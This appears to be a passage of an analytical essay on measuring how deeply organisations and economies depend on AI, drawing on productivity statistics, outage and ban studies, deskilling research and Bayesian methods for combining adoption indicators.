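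Some observers credit AI with faster US productivity growth. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, and puts annual growth from then until the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7%. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* links that quarter's rise to heavy investment in AI.

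The time-savings data allow a check on this. By the third quarter of 2025, generative AI was saving 1.75% of working hours. That is the most it could have added to output per hour by that route, over the whole period. How much of the acceleration it could explain depends on what growth would have been without it:

| Growth without AI | Additional growth by the third quarter of 2025 | Largest share AI could explain |
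|---|---|---|
| 1.5% a year, as in 2007–2019 | about 3.3% | about half |
| 2.2% a year, the average since 1947 | about 1.4% | all of it |

Economists who agree on every figure about AI can still disagree about whether its effect is visible in productivity growth if they measure that growth against different trends. Under either trend, the timing fits the AI explanation poorly, because few firms can have changed their work within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and time savings have built up gradually since.

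Comparing industries might help, since they all share the same interest rates and national mood. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) made this comparison in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*. According to SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, they found that industries whose workers saved one percentage point more of their time had productivity growth 2.7 percentage points further above its earlier trend. The correlation was 0.32, so time savings account for about a tenth of the variation, and the economists don't present the link as causal.

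The 2.7 figure is too large to be the effect of the saved time, because saving one more hour in a hundred should raise output per hour by only about 1%. Either workers greatly underreport the time they save, or industries that were already speeding up for other reasons also adopted AI sooner. The second explanation seems more likely, because information and technical services have money, data and staff who like new software. I would treat the correlation only as a hint that AI is contributing to productivity growth.

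Hiring is also hard to interpret. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output rose by 2.6% while hours worked rose by 0.2%. This pattern could come from firms using AI to grow without recruiting, as many of Anthropic's customers say they do, or from firms that are nervous about the economy and working their existing staff harder. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggests that weak hiring may itself be holding productivity back.

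Manufacturing output per hour fell by 0.1% over the year and has risen by only 0.3% a year since 2019. This could be a sign of shallow use, since few firms use AI in production, but a sector full of older plants in the early part of a J-curve would show the same weak growth.

### Four explanations for a missing effect

Where a productivity effect really is missing, there are four competing explanations. They imply different outcomes over the next few years and different losses if AI disappeared today.

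| Explanation | What later data should show | Loss if AI vanished today |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow use | Little gain until AI assists far more than 6.3% of working hours; the few heavy users are already ahead of similar firms | Small at most organisations |
| Lag | Firms that embed AI fall behind similar firms, then overtake them | Small at first, growing as firms drop their old methods |
| Mismeasurement | Unusually fast growth once reorganisation tails off, or better quality that never enters the statistics | Possibly large already |
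| Saved time not turned into output | Reported time savings keep rising while output per hour doesn't, until employers cut hours or hiring | Small, because staff have time to spare |

In the last row, AI use can be heavy, and even embedded, with very little dependence. If AI saves a clerk an hour a day and the clerk spends it on longer breaks, the saving doesn't appear in productivity statistics. When the AI fails, the clerk can give up the extra break time and finish the usual work by hand. The clerk loses this slack once the employer notices the spare hour and assigns more work.

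There is some evidence for each explanation. The 6.3% figure points to shallow use, as does the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* (2026), in which most firms in the bank's district described their use as experimental or limited. The evidence from American factories supports a lag, at least for older kinds of AI. The new checking and integration work in Denmark could be an unmeasured investment, or it could be using up the time that AI saves. These explanations can all be true of the same economy, since a firm may use AI in few hours, waste half of the time it saves and still be paying for a reorganisation.

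Lag is the explanation most open to abuse, because its defenders can always ask for more time. A forecaster who believes in it should name a date by which the gains should appear. In the factory data, firms that used AI in 2017 had grown faster by 2021. If the same timing applied to language models, firms that embedded them in 2024 should be pulling ahead of similar firms by 2028. If they aren't, shallow use or wasted time becomes the better explanation. The comparison has to include firms that closed, because results from survivors alone could appear to confirm the lag even if it were wrong.

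Time savings are worth watching for the same reason. They rose only from 2.16% to 2.17% of hours between the first and second quarters of 2026. One flat quarter means little, but several in a row would count against the view that large gains are accumulating unseen. Even then, the evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because a heavy user who goes from saving five hours to saving fifteen stays in the top bracket.

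### What a forecaster may infer from a zero

Finding no clear effect of AI in national productivity statistics is only weak evidence that its use is shallow. Suppose a forecaster thinks deep and shallow use are equally likely. Because of the noise and delays described above, they expect to find no clear effect 80% of the time even if use is deep, compared with 95% of the time if it is shallow. If they then find no clear effect, their probability that use is shallow should rise from 50% to 95 ÷ (95 + 80), or about 54%.

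Finding no productivity effect in a single organisation can be much stronger evidence of shallow use. If an insurer counts the claims each team closes, the effect of two years of heavy AI use would be hard to miss. Suppose the chance of finding no effect despite deep use is 20% instead of 80%. The same calculation then gives an 83% probability that use is shallow.

National figures can still rule out extreme claims. If AI had come to save a fifth of all working hours within three years, and workers had turned all of that time into measured output, productivity growth would have been about six percentage points a year higher. Total productivity growth is 2.4%. Anyone who believes that AI already does a large share of the economy's work has to explain why so little of that work shows up in measured output.

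The data on hours also narrow the estimate of how much output the economy would lose without generative AI. The earlier estimate, based on data on tasks, ran from about 2% if users could still do the work unaided to about a fifth if they couldn't. The lower end hardly changes, at 2.1%, but the upper end drops to about 8%, because the data on tasks count a whole task even where AI helps with a small part of it. Both limits assume that workers turn all their saved time into output, and leave out AI that workers don't notice.

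Productivity growth doesn't measure whether an organisation could still operate without AI, and this omission matters most for the organisations a forecaster should worry about. Suppose a bank checks every payment with a small model, which replaced older screening software of about the same cost and speed. The switch added nothing to the bank's productivity, but if the bank has since cancelled the old software, a failure of the model would stop its payments.

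## What happens when AI is taken away?

A bank that has cancelled its old screening software will learn how much it depends on the new model when that model fails. D(t) is the share of output lost when AI is unavailable for a time t. To measure it, outsiders need to know the organisation's output without AI, which they can normally observe only during an outage, a ban or a forced change of supplier. They also have to estimate what the organisation would have produced without the disruption.

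Suppose a support team answers 1,000 questions in a normal week and 850 in a holiday week when its assistant is down. In the same holiday week, a similar team at another company, whose assistant kept working, answers 950 questions instead of its usual 1,000. With its assistant, the first team would presumably have answered about 950 too, so D is better estimated as 1 − 850/950, or 10.5%, than as the 15% drop from a normal week.

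A good comparison group does the same kind of work on the same days, keeps its AI throughout, and doesn't benefit from the other group's interruption. If customers of the interrupted company take their questions to the comparison company, the comparison company's output rises and the estimate of D comes out too high. The cause of the interruption also matters, because a cloud failure can take down both the assistant and the customer database. A simple comparison would then attribute the effects of both failures to the missing AI.

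Researchers often don't know who in a group uses AI, so they measure the loss across the whole group, which is smaller than the loss among users. If a quarter of the group uses AI and each user loses 20% of their output without it, the group's output falls by 5%.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned in late April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to study more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban began and four after.

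The study found no significant overall effect on output. On an average day about 23% of users recorded some productive activity, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than about 4% in that share. Among less experienced users the share rose by roughly 10% for two working days, then the effect shrank. D was negative for them, possibly because they had been losing time to faulty code from ChatGPT. The only clear decline was in closing reported problems, a fairly routine task, which became about a third less common.

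The paper's first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), had a more dramatic result. It reported that releases of finished software by Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered. Such releases were rare, and broader measures of the same developers' output showed no significant change. The 2024 paper supersedes this version, so the 50% figure isn't a reliable basis for forecasts.

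Workarounds probably helped keep the losses small. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped within days, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the chatbots Claude and Bard also remained available. The study therefore estimates the loss from banning one chatbot while workarounds existed, which is a much milder test than removing all AI.

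Four days may also be too short to show the full effect. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the whole ban. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced code production by 6.4% and the uptake of new programming languages by 8.4%. They argue that a brief window can miss much of the damage because software moves through design, coding and testing. D would then have been close to zero after four days and about 6% over four weeks, as one would expect if programmers first finished work already under way.

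The two papers disagree about beginners, though. Bonabi and colleagues found that less experienced programmers gained the most output from having ChatGPT. The studies measured output differently and used different comparison countries. Both also depend on a single event in one country, so anything else that affected Italian programmers that April could distort either result. The 6.4% figure is the better guide to the effect of a month without ChatGPT because it covers a month.

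Investors reacted more strongly than programmers did. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the country's month-long ban on ChatGPT. Losing a chatbot for a month could hardly reduce a company's value by that much, so investors may have feared a much longer ban.

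All of this evidence is now dated. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy blocked it, and most people used it by typing questions into a chat window. Hardly anyone had used it long enough to lose the ability to work without it.

### Outages in 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence comes from a registry of AI provider outages from January 2025 to October 2026, which Wu (2026) assembled in *AIDA*. It includes 709 disruptions lasting between one hour and one day that affected developers using models from 17 companies. OpenAI's disruptions lasted about five hours on average and Anthropic's just under three. Outages can therefore reveal D over a few hours, but seldom over a week.

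Wu matched the registry to Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both the release of new trading programs and the trades they make. Wu could therefore separate AI's role in writing software from any role in running it. After an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of operators releasing a new trading program changed as follows.

| Day | Operators releasing a program (normal = 1) | 95% confidence interval |
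|---|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 0.67 | 0.49–0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57–1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51–0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90–1.69 |

Over the four days, operators made about 15% fewer releases than normal, a loss of roughly 0.6 of a normal day's releases. This estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from almost nothing to 31%. If the daily estimates are right, nearly half of the net shortfall came after the disruption day, probably because the outage had also delayed programs at an earlier stage of development. D(t) only covers the period until the AI comes back, so it would exclude these later losses.

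Programs that were already running kept trading. During outage hours, arbitrage trades, which exploit price differences between markets, ran at 99% of their normal rate. These programs have to act within milliseconds, and a call to a language model takes seconds, so they couldn't have used one for each trade.

The study's comparisons are unusually careful. The number of operators releasing contracts of any kind barely changed, and most of those contracts had nothing to do with trading, so a holiday or a general slowdown is an unlikely explanation. Allowing for cloud failures on the same day made no difference to the result. But liquidations, in which a program repays part of a borrower's loan in exchange for discounted collateral, don't fit the pattern. They ran at only about a quarter to a half of their normal rate during outages. Liquidations come in bursts when prices move, so the timing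 may be a coincidence, but Wu leaves the shortfall unexplained. Someone who had studied only liquidations might have concluded that the programs already running needed AI.

Crypto traders are an unusual group, but the difference between using AI to build a product and using it to run one applies to other firms. If a games company's programmers lose their coding agent for a day, the next update may be late, but customers can keep playing the current version. If the company also uses a language model to voice its characters, players will notice an outage of that model immediately.

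Investors also seem to trade less when ChatGPT is down. Singapore Management University reports that research by one of its professors found a fall of roughly 10% in stock trading volume during outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found a 5.6% fall among retail investors and no significant effect in a placebo test. These figures suggest that many investors don't switch to another model straight away. They are poor estimates of lost output, because an investor who buys the same shares later may have lost nothing.

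### The Pentagon changes supplier

Most outages end before an organisation has to find another supplier, but the US Defense Department had to find several after a contract dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic wanted terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens or fully autonomous weapons. The department refused, designated the company a supply-chain risk early in 2026, and began moving its classified work to other models.

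About half a year later, on 10 September, Emil Michael, the official in charge of research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work had moved; he also said that Maven, a system the military uses to analyse intelligence, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An appeals court upheld the exclusion later that month (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). By early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre (2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*).

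Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". He also said the transition had "been great" and that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT, but he would be unlikely to admit that the change had hurt operations.

The case is good evidence about how long a forced switch can take, but weak evidence about D, because the department switched its systems gradually and could use the old models until it had replaced them. After an overnight cut-off, staff would have had to run each system without AI until a new model was ready. Six months is probably near the slow end for a switch, since an office that only uses a chatbot can change supplier in an afternoon.

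One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved what took four hours on government systems. Taken literally, that gives a D of 92% for this person's work. But the figure rests on one person's guess, and the official blamed the government platform's lack of agents, API access and a connection to email, so the comparison is between two sets of tools, not between Claude and no AI.

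### Can people still do the work?

Estimates of R, the share of AI-dependent output that a fallback can maintain, often assume that people can work as well without AI as they did before they started using it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether this is true of doctors.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. They counted only procedures in which the doctor worked without the software, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced. They found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after, a relative fall of 21%.

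Chance is unlikely to explain a fall this large, but other changes might. The study wasn't randomised, and the two periods were in different seasons. The mix of patients may also have shifted. If doctors tended to use the software on patients at higher risk, those they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for several factors, but they could only adjust for what they had recorded.

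Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have looked less carefully, rather than lost skill, because they had got used to a screen that highlighted things for them. Less careful looking would matter just as much on the first day of an outage, but attention would probably return sooner than a lost skill.

The Polish figures also show how an organisation could come to depend on AI that hasn't improved its results. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a paper on a prospective trial, notes that recent studies of routine practice have questioned the benefit of such software. Suppose the software left detection in the Polish centres unchanged at 28.4%. An analyst who used the rate from before the software was introduced as the "without AI" figure would estimate D at zero. Using the later unassisted rate gives 1 − 22.4/28.4, or 21%.

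Some evidence points the other way. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally, though the study covered only six doctors. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, the staff kept their faster pace, apparently because they had learned its methods. Their D in a short outage was therefore close to zero, even though the assistant had made them more productive.

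Randomised experiments avoid the problem of changing patients, but their results also conflict. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading-comprehension problems, about half of them with AI at first. On the last three problems, which everyone did without AI, those who had used it earlier solved 76% and the others 89%. The former AI users also skipped more problems. By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign that using AI for a task worsened people's answers to follow-up questions without it. Less educated participants even did slightly better.

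The type of test may explain the difference. The follow-up questions were about the task that participants had just completed, so they could reuse what the AI had told them. The reading experiment gave people new problems. An outage at work is more like the reading experiment, because new cases keep arriving. Both experiments measured performance soon after people had used AI, so neither shows what happens after two years of daily use.

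Managers can't tell how well staff would work without AI by watching them work with it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants scored higher on logic puzzles with AI than they did afterwards without it. A department that does excellent work with AI may have few people who could do that work alone.

### What financial supervisors ask

Financial supervisors prefer to learn about dependence before a bank's model fails. Ordinary surveys mostly cover whether a firm uses AI and for what. Supervisors also want to know how critical a use is, who supplies it and how easily the firm could replace the supplier. FSB (2025), the Financial Stability Board's summary of its report on monitoring AI, calls these concerns criticality, concentration and substitutability. Criticality is related to S, the share of output that passes through AI, and substitutability is related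 to R. Concentration concerns the financial system more than any single firm.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% of firms used AI. A third of their AI uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. The top three suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. Two banks with different models were therefore quite likely to run them on the same company's computers.

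The 2026 edition of the survey also covers agents, and its results should appear by the end of the year, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Whittaker, 2026).

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with IT suppliers and to distinguish those that support critical or important functions. Supervisors can pool the registers to see, before a supplier fails, how many banks rely on it. But the registers list IT contracts rather than AI uses, so a model inside a larger software package can be easy to miss.

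Financial supervisors still have large gaps in their data. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that the Financial Stability Board said their monitoring was at an "early stage" and found dependence on outside suppliers particularly hard to track.

### A test for one organisation

An outsider can test a single organisation with five questions, which combine the supervisors' concerns with the survey questions proposed earlier:

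1. Which process would stop or slow down without AI, and how much of the organisation's output passes through it?
2. How long could the process be down before the organisation broke a rule, lost customers or hurt someone?
3. How many people can still do the AI's part, and how much could they get through in a day?
4. Is a second supplier already connected, and does it use a different model and a different cloud?
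5. When did the organisation last run the process without AI, and what share of normal output did it manage?

A hypothetical benefits office decides 1,000 applications a day. AI handles 800 of them, and 25 caseworkers decide the other 200, or eight each. The office believes that each caseworker could decide 12 a day in an emergency. If so, it would decide 300 a day without AI, so D is 70%.

But suppose the law gives the office ten working days to decide each application. If 1,000 new ones arrive every day and the caseworkers take the oldest first, they will reach those from day 4 by day 14, and the office will begin to miss its deadline only then. The office depends heavily on AI but can tolerate an outage of more than two weeks, whereas a hospital laboratory with the same D might not be able to tolerate an hour.

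The office has a contract with a second supplier, but nobody has connected that supplier's model to the case files. The office has never rehearsed an outage, so the figure of 12 applications a day is a guess. If caseworkers could manage only their usual eight, D would be 80% and the office would miss its first deadlines after about 12 days. The fifth question therefore deserves the most weight, because a one-day rehearsal, even if it goes badly, is better evidence than a detailed plan that nobody has tried.

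Organisations won't always answer such questions, but outsiders can sometimes observe what happens during an outage. Wu's registry is public, and most providers publish their own incident histories. If the office reports its decisions daily, an outsider can compare the number made on days with long outages to the number made on the same weekdays in earlier weeks. A drop on several such days would be good evidence of dependence. If there is no drop, the fallback may work, or the office may use a different provider.

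### When many firms share a provider

The test covers one organisation at a time, but the total loss from an outage also depends on how many organisations lose their AI at once. Suppose 100 firms of equal size each lose their AI on 1% of days, and each loses half its output on those days. On average they lose 0.5% of their combined output, whoever supplies their AI.

If 100 firms use separate AI suppliers, each of which fails independently on one day in 100, an average of one firm is down each day, and ten or more are down together on fewer than one day in a million. If all 100 share one supplier with the same failure rate, they all go down together on one day in 100, and their combined output halves that day.

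Between these extremes, the variance of the number of firms that are down on a given day is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ],

where n is the number of firms, p is the chance that any one of them is down, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two. With separate suppliers ρ is 0, and the standard deviation is about one firm. With one shared supplier ρ is 1, and it is about ten. A correlation of only 0.1 already raises it to 3.3, so a modest amount of sharing makes bad days much worse.

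Fallbacks are also less reliable when everyone needs them at once. Half of the businesses on Ramp that buy AI pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, which should help if one of the two fails. But if all of OpenAI's customers moved their work to Anthropic at once, they might overload it. In Wu's registry, too much demand caused 19% of the model makers' disruptions with a stated cause. Temporary staff would also run short if many organisations needed them at the same time.

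Rivals can't step in either when the same outage hits them. If one online shop's ordering system fails, its customers can buy elsewhere, so the shop loses far more than the economy does. If every shop's system fails, customers have to wait or go without. The economy then loses more, though each shop may lose less than it would have alone because competitors can't take its customers. Adding up estimates of D from separate outages would miss both effects.

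A second supplier is also less useful if it shares something with the first. Wu's registry records 838 hours of disruption for developers at Anthropic and 887 at OpenAI over about 22 months, or a little over 5% of the time each. If these disruptions were unrelated, they would overlap for about two hours a month. Many were probably partial, so simultaneous full outages would be rarer.

Outages at different AI providers can be related, because two model makers that rent computers from the same cloud company can go down together. Failures at cloud companies caused 27% of the disruptions with a stated cause. The share among all disruptions could be much higher or lower, because 95% of the providers' status reports give no cause.

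## How should a forecaster combine the indicators?

Different indicators of AI use can have a common cause. A press release, a job posting and a jump in token use may all come from one pilot project, and a forecaster who treats them as three independent pieces of evidence will be too confident.

### Fix the quantity first

A forecaster should first specify the organisations, level of use and date the forecast covers. "How deeply will banks use AI?" is too vague to answer, so a forecaster could instead ask what share of US banks with at least 250 employees will have AI embedded in payment screening on 31 December 2027. That question has an answer, even if nobody observes it perfectly.

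The next step is to check which sources can see the chosen level.

| Source | What it measures | Usual delay | Direction of bias | Deepest level it can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company statements | Claims about AI | Up to a year for annual reports | Mostly too high, though firms hide some uses | Announced adoption |
| BTOS | Firms that say they used AI in the last two weeks | About three weeks | Too low, especially for large firms | Any use; some embedded use in supplements |
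| Executive surveys | Employment at firms that use AI | Months | Probably too high | Any use |
| Worker surveys | Workers, hours and tasks | One to three months | Too low for AI inside other software | Regular use |
| Payment records | Firms that pay for AI | Weeks, then revisions | Too high for the average firm | Any use |
| Telemetry | Tokens, messages, agent sessions | Whenever the provider publishes | Too high for the typical firm, because heavy users dominate totals | Regular use, delegation |
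| Job postings | Duties that employers advertise | Weeks, but the work may start months later | Too high for unfilled posts, too low for bought-in AI | Embedded use |
| National productivity data | Output per hour | Weeks, but effects may take years | Too low | Embedded use, indirectly |
| Outages | Output lost | Hours for an observer, a year or more for a study | Too low for longer outages | Operational dependence |
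| Rehearsals without AI | Output kept | A day, if the firm publishes it | Loss too low if staff prepared for the day | Operational dependence |

Delays in the data matter because AI use is growing fast. The executive survey that found that 78% of employment was at firms using AI dates from November 2025. BTOS results for the two weeks to 4 October 2026 came out on 22 October, according to Willison. The BTOS rate rose by about seven points between November 2025 and October 2026, so a forecaster should adjust older figures before comparing them with new ones.

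### One firm

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a hypothetical US insurer with 600 staff has embedded AI in claims handling. About 41% of firms with at least 250 employees tell the Census Bureau that they use AI. If we guess that a quarter of those have embedded it in a main process, the base rate is about 10%.

Each new piece of evidence changes the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

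A signal's likelihood ratio is the share of firms with embedded use that show the signal, divided by the share of other firms that show it. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The rates below are also invented, and a forecaster should replace them with better estimates when they are available.

| Signal | Firms with embedded use | Other firms | Likelihood ratio | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
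| None yet | | | | 10% |
| Press release about AI | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Job posting for someone to integrate AI | 40% | 8% | 5 | 45% |
| Heavy agent use | 40% | 5% | 8 | 87% |
| Documented fallback test | 10% | 1.1% | 9 | 98% |

The press release barely changes the estimate, because so many firms without embedded use issue one. The last three signals account for most of the 98% estimate, which is too high.

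Multiplying the ratios assumes that, among firms without embedded use, one signal doesn't make another more likely. But some of those firms are running large pilots. They announce the pilots, run agents in them and advertise for people to build them, so they look much like firms with embedded use.

Suppose a tenth of the firms without embedded use are running such a pilot. Of these, 60% issue a press release, 30% advertise for an integrator, 40% use agents heavily and 2% document a fallback test. The remaining firms show each signal just often enough to leave the "other firms" column above unchanged. Out of 100,000 firms, this many would show every signal up to that point:

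| Signals so far | Embedded use | Pilot only | Neither | Share with embedded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 9,000 | 81,000 | 10% |
| Press release | 6,000 | 5,400 | 30,780 | 14% |
| Job posting as well | 2,400 | 1,620 | 1,693 | 42% |
| Heavy agent use as well | 960 | 648 | 19 | 59% |
| Fallback test as well | 96 | 13 | 0 | 88% |

After the third signal, the probability is 59%, not 87%. Agent use rules out nearly all the firms where nothing is happening, but the job posting had already ruled out most of them. Neither signal does much to distinguish a pilot from a finished system.

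Double counting is even worse when the signals are copies. If six news sites rewrite the insurer's press release and a forecaster applies the ratio of 1.5 six times, the probability rises from 10% to 56% because of one announcement. Before multiplying, it helps to ask how often a firm that showed the earlier signals but had not embedded AI would also show the new one.

Missing signals are also evidence. In this example, 60% of firms with embedded use have no integration posting, compared with 92% of other firms, so the absence of a posting has a likelihood ratio of about 0.65. The absence of a fallback test is very weak evidence, since 90% of firms with embedded use don't have one either.

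The forecaster needs separate estimates for embedded use and for dependence, because a fallback test can raise one and lower the other. Running the test at all suggests that the firm has embedded AI in its work, but the result may show that the firm barely depends on it. D(1 day) for claims is about 3% if the insurer's staff settled 97% of the usual claims on a day without AI, and 60% if they settled 40%.

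### A whole economy

For an economy, a forecaster can multiply shares. Suppose the quantity is the share of all US work tasks that daily AI users hand over to AI:

share of employment at firms that use AI × share of their staff who use it daily × share of those workers' tasks that they delegate.

| Factor | Low | Central | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment at firms that use AI | 32% | 54% | 78% | 2.4 |
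| Staff there who use AI daily | 15% | 26% | 50% | 3.3 |
| Tasks those workers delegate | 2% | 6% | 20% | 10 |
| Product | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.8% | 81 |

The low figure for employment is the employment-weighted BTOS rate that The Culled Criterion reports. The other two, 54% for language models and 78% for any AI, come from the executive survey in Allen. Allen considers the 78% a good upper bound on the share of workers who have access to AI tools at work.

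No survey measures the second factor directly, but worker surveys give the share of all workers who use AI daily. That share was 12% in November 2025, according to Allen, and 16% in Gallup's poll of August 2026. The surveys differ, but the first figure had been growing by 32% a year, which would have brought it to about 15% by August. If all daily users work at firms that use AI, the second factor is at least 12 ÷ 78, or 15%, and at most 16 ÷ 32, or 50%.

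This calculation also shows what is wrong with the bottom row of the table. The first two factors can't both be high, because their product is the share of workers who use AI daily, and that is somewhere between 12% and 16%. A forecaster who multiplies the two highs gets 39%, more than twice what any of these surveys found. Using the measured share instead gives:

- low: 12% × 2% = 0.24%
- central: 14% × 6% = 0.8%
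- high: 16% × 20% = 3.2%

The high estimate is now 13 times the low one, down from 81 times. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the share of tasks that workers delegate. Even if a perfect survey found that exactly 14% of workers use AI daily, the estimate would still range from 0.28% to 2.8%. A rough survey showing that workers delegate between 4% and 12% of tasks would narrow the estimate far more, to between 0.5% and 1.9%.

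The delegation range is a judgement. Its upper end is based on Anthropic's engineers, more than half of whom said in 2025 that they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Agents have improved since, but few workers elsewhere use them as much. Data on work hours provide a check on the range. The FRED Blog reports that generative AI assisted 6.3% of US work hours in the second quarter of 2026. If daily users, who are 16% of workers, accounted for all of those hours, AI would assist about 39% of their work hours, and they would normally delegate only a fraction of that.

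The result doesn't cover a bank whose payments all pass through one small model, because no worker there "uses" the model. It also doesn't estimate lost output, because some workers could take back their delegated tasks within minutes.

### Do firms do what they say they will?

BTOS asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months, so a forecaster can compare their plans with what happened. Highfill and Samuels did this for 2023 to 2026 in *AI Expectations and Outcomes* and found that adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then briefly faster, and recently close to plan. The average error was within two percentage points, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. But the adoption rate was 10% or less for most of the period, so a two-point error would be large relative to the rate.

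Two parts of this record are uncertain. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, and that it grew by 14%. But the BTOS rate rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024, an increase of 46%. The two sources may average the data differently, but the early "slower than expected" phase needs better evidence. The faster phase may partly reflect the change of wording in November 2025, which came after some businesses had stated their plans and before they gave their later answers.

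The comparisons since then are cleaner. Businesses' stated plans in late 2025 came within about a percentage point of actual use in the second quarter of 2026, while a forecast of no change from December's 17.7% would have been off by about four points by late June.

In the next round, businesses' plans understated how many would be using AI. Grundy and Breaux report that between December 2025 and May 2026, the share expecting to use AI within six months never rose above 23%. The actual rate was 25.0% by 1 November, according to Kent Applied, and it had already reached 24.6% before the bureau changed the term for AI in its question. Businesses surveyed in early May therefore underestimated future use by about two points or more. Finance and professional services had also underestimated their growth in AI use in the previous round.

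Plans are still the best simple guide to whether firms will use AI at all six months ahead, as long as the forecaster allows for a couple of points of error, more likely upwards at the moment. They are not a guide to how deeply firms will use it. Highfill and Samuels also checked whether industries that adopted AI in 2016–2018 achieved their aims. Industries that had wanted to automate labour showed no statistically significant relative fall in labour's contribution to output growth. A firm that says it is buying AI to replace clerks may therefore still employ them years later.

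### Fitting a curve too early

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last likely users join. The usual formula is

a(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where a(t) is the adoption rate at time t, K is the ceiling, r sets the speed and t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The trouble is that early data contain almost no information about K.

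The BTOS rate went from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. A curve with any ceiling above 24.6% can pass exactly through both points:

| Ceiling (K) | Late April 2026 | October 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.4% | 28% | 30% |
| 60% | 20.8% | 34% | 54% |
| 100% | 20.7% | 35% | 73% |

The actual rate in late April was between 19.5% and 19.8%. This is weak evidence against a ceiling of 30%, but it doesn't help distinguish a ceiling of 60% from one of 100%. The three curves are within seven points of each other in 2027 and 43 points apart at the end of 2030. So a fitted curve is tolerable for forecasting a year ahead, but a long-range forecast based on one depends mostly on the ceiling the forecaster assumed.

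Small dips make curves fitted to early data even less reliable. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* lists 33.3%, 31.0% and 32.7% of workers in three successive quarters from mid-2024. A curve fitted to those figures would have shown adoption levelling off at about a third. Bick and colleagues report that it had reached 45% by May 2026. In late 2025 The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* likewise treated a one-point fall in its employment-weighted BTOS estimate, to 11%, as a sign that demand was "surprisingly flimsy". Reported use has risen in most rounds since.

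Older technologies can suggest a plausible speed. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the personal computer, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. The comparison depends on those starting dates, and it covers any use, not just embedded use.

### Crossing a break in the series

When a survey changes its question, it is safest to fit growth separately before and after the change. Willison's chart of BTOS data does this and leaves a gap between the two wordings.

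A forecaster who still needs one long series, for instance to compare 2024 with 2026, should link the old and new wordings with a range of factors. The change of wording in November 2025 multiplied the reported rate by about 1.5 in professional services and 2.6 in manufacturing. Applying these factors to the 5.4% reported in February 2024 gives between 8% and 14% under the newer wording. The range is wide, but a single factor would hide the uncertainty about the true value.

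### What forecasters have predicted

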